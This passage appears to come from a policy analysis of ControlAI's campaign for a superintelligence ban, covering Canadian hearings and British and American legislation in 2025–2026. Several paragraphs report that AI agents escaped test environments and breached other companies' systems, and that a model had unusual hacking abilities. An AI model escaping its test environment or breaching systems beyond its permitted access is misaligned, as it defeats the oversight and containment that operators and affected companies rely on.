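In Canada, the most visible result of ControlAI's work has been a series of parliamentary hearings. The Commons ethics committee agreed to study AI, its challenges and how Canada should regulate it (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025). According to a transcript published by the Parliament of Canada, Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety firm Conjecture, urged the country at one meeting to prevent superintelligence from being developed on its soil. He also called for an international agreement to restrict AI systems that can improve themselves.

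The next witness was Gabriel Alfour, another co-founder of Conjecture, who had also co-written ControlAI's proposal for a $50 million budget. The committee was hearing the campaign's case from people close to it, which is a real achievement for an organisation with one employee in the country. But the committee was studying AI in general and might well have done so without ControlAI, so the group's influence is easier to see in the choice of witnesses than in the decision to hold hearings.

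Hearings are also a weak test of the Canadian signers' commitment. They had endorsed negotiations on an international prohibition, but committee members can hear evidence on that question without taking a position. lgonza credits ControlAI's briefings with leading to the hearings, and lists no comparable result in Germany, where ControlAI has one public supporter.

### Why AI rose up the agenda in 2026

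The pledges are one of several possible explanations for this activity. In the same year, AI systems became much better at hacking, companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests, and some company leaders began asking for slower development. The order of events helps distinguish between these explanations.

ControlAI had more than 100 British signers by December 2025. The Lords debates followed in January and the amendment in March, before most of the year's alarming news. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, only in April, so that can't have inspired clause 12. These early steps probably owe more to ControlAI than to anything else that happened in 2026. The group helped Fairfax with his speech and Sobel with his clause, but politicians can accept briefings and drafting help without signing a pledge.

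By the June debate, supporters had better arguments. Sobel and Ward both cited Mythos. Ward added that the Trump administration, which generally opposes strict rules for technology companies, had just imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds. Neither MP mentioned having signed a statement or how many colleagues had. They were trying to persuade a minister, who is more likely to respond to a security threat than to a campaign group's list of signatories.

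The security incidents best explain why so much happened in September. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had admitted that AI agents had escaped from test environments and breached other companies' systems. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to fears of AI escaping human control, and Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) links the American bill to the same fears. Journalists' accounts don't prove why politicians acted, but these fit the evidence. Legislators in both countries proposed a ban within about two weeks of each other, although Britain had a long public list of supporters and the United States had none. Something both countries experienced is a more likely cause than a list that only Britain had.

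In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slowing down, too late to explain the January debates or the March amendment. Their support may have reassured some signatories of the letter to Burnham that they would not look hostile to technology, and may have weakened the argument that only people who didn't understand AI were worried about it. But supporting a slowdown is different from supporting a ban, and ministers could cite the same leaders to defend a more moderate policy. ControlAI had been quoting company heads on the risk of extinction since its first briefings, so its signers already knew that some of the industry shared their concern.

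The explanations also overlap. When the incidents became public, ControlAI already had a draft bill, an MP willing to introduce it and dozens of politicians who had heard its argument. British legislators would probably have reacted more slowly without that preparation, and asked for something less specific than a ban on superintelligence. Sobel might still have introduced his bill if the incidents hadn't happened, but probably fewer than 70 colleagues would have signed a letter supporting it.

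The October amendment is harder to credit to the signers. The government had refused both of their main requests a month earlier, and the powers it then proposed were designed for investigating security incidents. Ministers would probably have wanted such powers after the escapes even without ControlAI's pledge campaign. If the campaign had any influence, it was in making an existing bill the obvious place to put the powers.
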